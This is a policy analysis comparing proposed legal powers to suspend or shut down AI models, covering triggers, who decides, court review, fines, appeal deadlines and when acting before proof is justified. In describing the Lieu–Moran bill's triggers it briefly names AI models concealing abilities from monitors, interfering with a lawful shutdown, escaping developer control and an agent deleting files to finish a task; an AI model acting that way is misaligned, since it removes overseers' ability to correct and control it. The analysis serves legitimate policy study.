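| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | Role of the courts |
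|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's June order | A security risk that the letter did not explain | Commerce secretary | The law excludes the usual form of review |
| Lieu–Moran bill | An incident that has already happened | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the intelligence director | A company can appeal after the order |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A judge, at the government's request | A judge has to agree before the government can block the model |
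| California's recommendations | An "emergency", which a law would have to define | The state | Left to future legislation |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No specific incident | Congress, by passing the law | The pause would not need a court order |

The Lieu–Moran bill has a lower threshold for harm than Anthropic's draft, but in some cases it would not allow an order until later. It covers a model that conceals its abilities from a monitoring system, interferes with a lawful shutdown or escapes its developer's control. It also covers unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If a company learned that its model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but nobody had used it to do so, the bill might not allow an order until people had died. Anthropic's draft could apply as soon as the risk became imminent.

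The Lieu–Moran trigger for a loss of control, however, is very broad. It includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover an AI agent that deletes files to finish a task faster. The bill requires orders to be "proportionate", which should protect a company from a shutdown over deleted files, but officials would initially decide what is proportionate.

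Neither trigger clearly fits the June case. Amazon's researchers, rather than the model, had set out to get past the safeguards, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to show that a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage was imminent. That would have been hard if weaker models could find the same flaws.

This is why some safety advocates object to Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the draft. The requirement to convince a judge would also protect companies from orders that officials could not justify, so the objection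 is strongest when a danger is serious but hard to prove in time.

Anthropic's draft relies on independent evaluators to find such dangers. They would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again may hesitate to report bad news, and the public may suspect this. In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9 per cent thought they designed them mainly to protect the public.

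### Penalties and end dates

The Lieu–Moran bill would let the government fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order. That may not deter a large company. If a model earned $50 million a day after running costs, its owner could pay the maximum fine and still make $30 million. The government could also go to court to enforce the order, which would probably worry the company more. The June letter threatened criminal penalties, which a company cannot treat as just another expense.

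A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. The department would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill also has no sunset clause for orders, and neither did the June letter.

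California still has to turn its recommendations into legislation that settles penalties, appeals and end dates. The governor-elect has promised to begin working with the legislature in January. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the outline of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, has a similarly vague trigger, a "serious and immediate danger". Unless a law describes the evidence that would meet such a standard, officials will have to decide during the emergency what the standard means.

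The Sanders–Casar bill has been in a Senate committee since September. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate, but his declaration had no legal force because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) reports that Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress.

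Even a president's emergency declaration might not be enough to switch off a model. It can let the president use economic sanctions powers, but according to Harvard Law Review, those are an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export controls. One reason is that Congress has barred the government from using sanctions powers to restrict "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers.

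### Acting first and reviewing later

A government may need to act before it can prove its case. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that suspending access first and judging the technical evidence later is the cautious choice. Officials may also need secrecy, because a public description of a jailbreak could teach attackers how to use it.

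Some arithmetic shows when acting first makes sense. Suppose a court needs three days to examine the evidence, and a shutdown costs users and the company $50 million a day. If the danger is real, leaving the model on would cause $10 billion in harm before the court could rule. A three-day shutdown costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds:

$150 million ÷ $10 billion = 1.5 per cent

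But if officials keep the model off for 18 days on the same untested evidence, the cost rises to $900 million, and the chance would have to exceed 9 per cent to justify the shutdown. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short shutdown but not a long one. This supports a power that lets officials act immediately but requires them to convince a judge within days. The numbers are invented, and a real government would be least sure of the probability at the start, when it mattered most.

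The calculation also leaves out the risk that officials abuse the power. A government that doesn't have to explain itself can punish a company it dislikes. There was reason to suspect this in June, because the Pentagon had already tried to blacklist Anthropic, the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. An administration official told Axios that those models were less capable than Mythos, which would be a legitimate reason to treat them differently. Without published evidence, the public could not tell which explanation was right.

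If people conclude that one emergency was a pretext, they may doubt the next warning, as many Americans doubted the oil shortage in the 1970s. Nobody has measured whether the June order had this effect. Evidence from the pandemic suggests that lost trust would affect compliance only slightly, but it could still make voters less willing to let the government keep the power.

Officials can keep a jailbreak secret from the public while sharing it with the company, which needs the details to fix it, and with a judge or congressional committee, who can examine the evidence in private. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick suggested a classified meeting for this reason. Officials could also publish the general reason for an order and the conditions for lifting it without describing the jailbreak.

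### When a company has to obey

Only one company had to obey in June, so officials did not need to convince millions of people that others were complying, or worry that the public would tire of the rules. Evidence on control aversion is also hard to apply here, because it comes from asking individuals about their own homes and bodies, while a company's managers answer to investors and lawyers.

Compliance still depends on having the means, as it did for workers who could not afford to isolate. Anthropic could not carry out the narrow order it received, so it had to impose a much broader restriction on its customers. The Lieu–Moran bill addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to be able to suspend particular accounts or uses as well as whole models. It also directs officials to consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of a model, which would reduce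 the burden on users who depend on it.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, just as fines for breaking isolation might have discouraged people from getting tested. The Lieu–Moran bill would require a company to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown may monitor its models less closely. The bill already allows lighter penalties for companies that report their own problems, which would reduce this incentive. Independent testing would also make it harder for companies to avoid finding problems.

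Equal treatment probably matters to companies too, since an unequal restriction can send their customers to a rival. After the suspension, Anthropic called for rules that apply equally to every developer of the most advanced models. A rule that covers all American developers would still leave foreign ones free to compete, and Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings, is Chinese.

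Voluntary cooperation after June is hard to interpret. Ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. Kessler later said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not ideal. This could be quasi-voluntary compliance by companies that mostly accept the scheme, or it could be fear of another letter. One reason for such fear is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another shutdown could have frightened investors.

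In June, users could switch to an older or rival model, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react if the government switched off a model that hospitals, banks and employers depended on.
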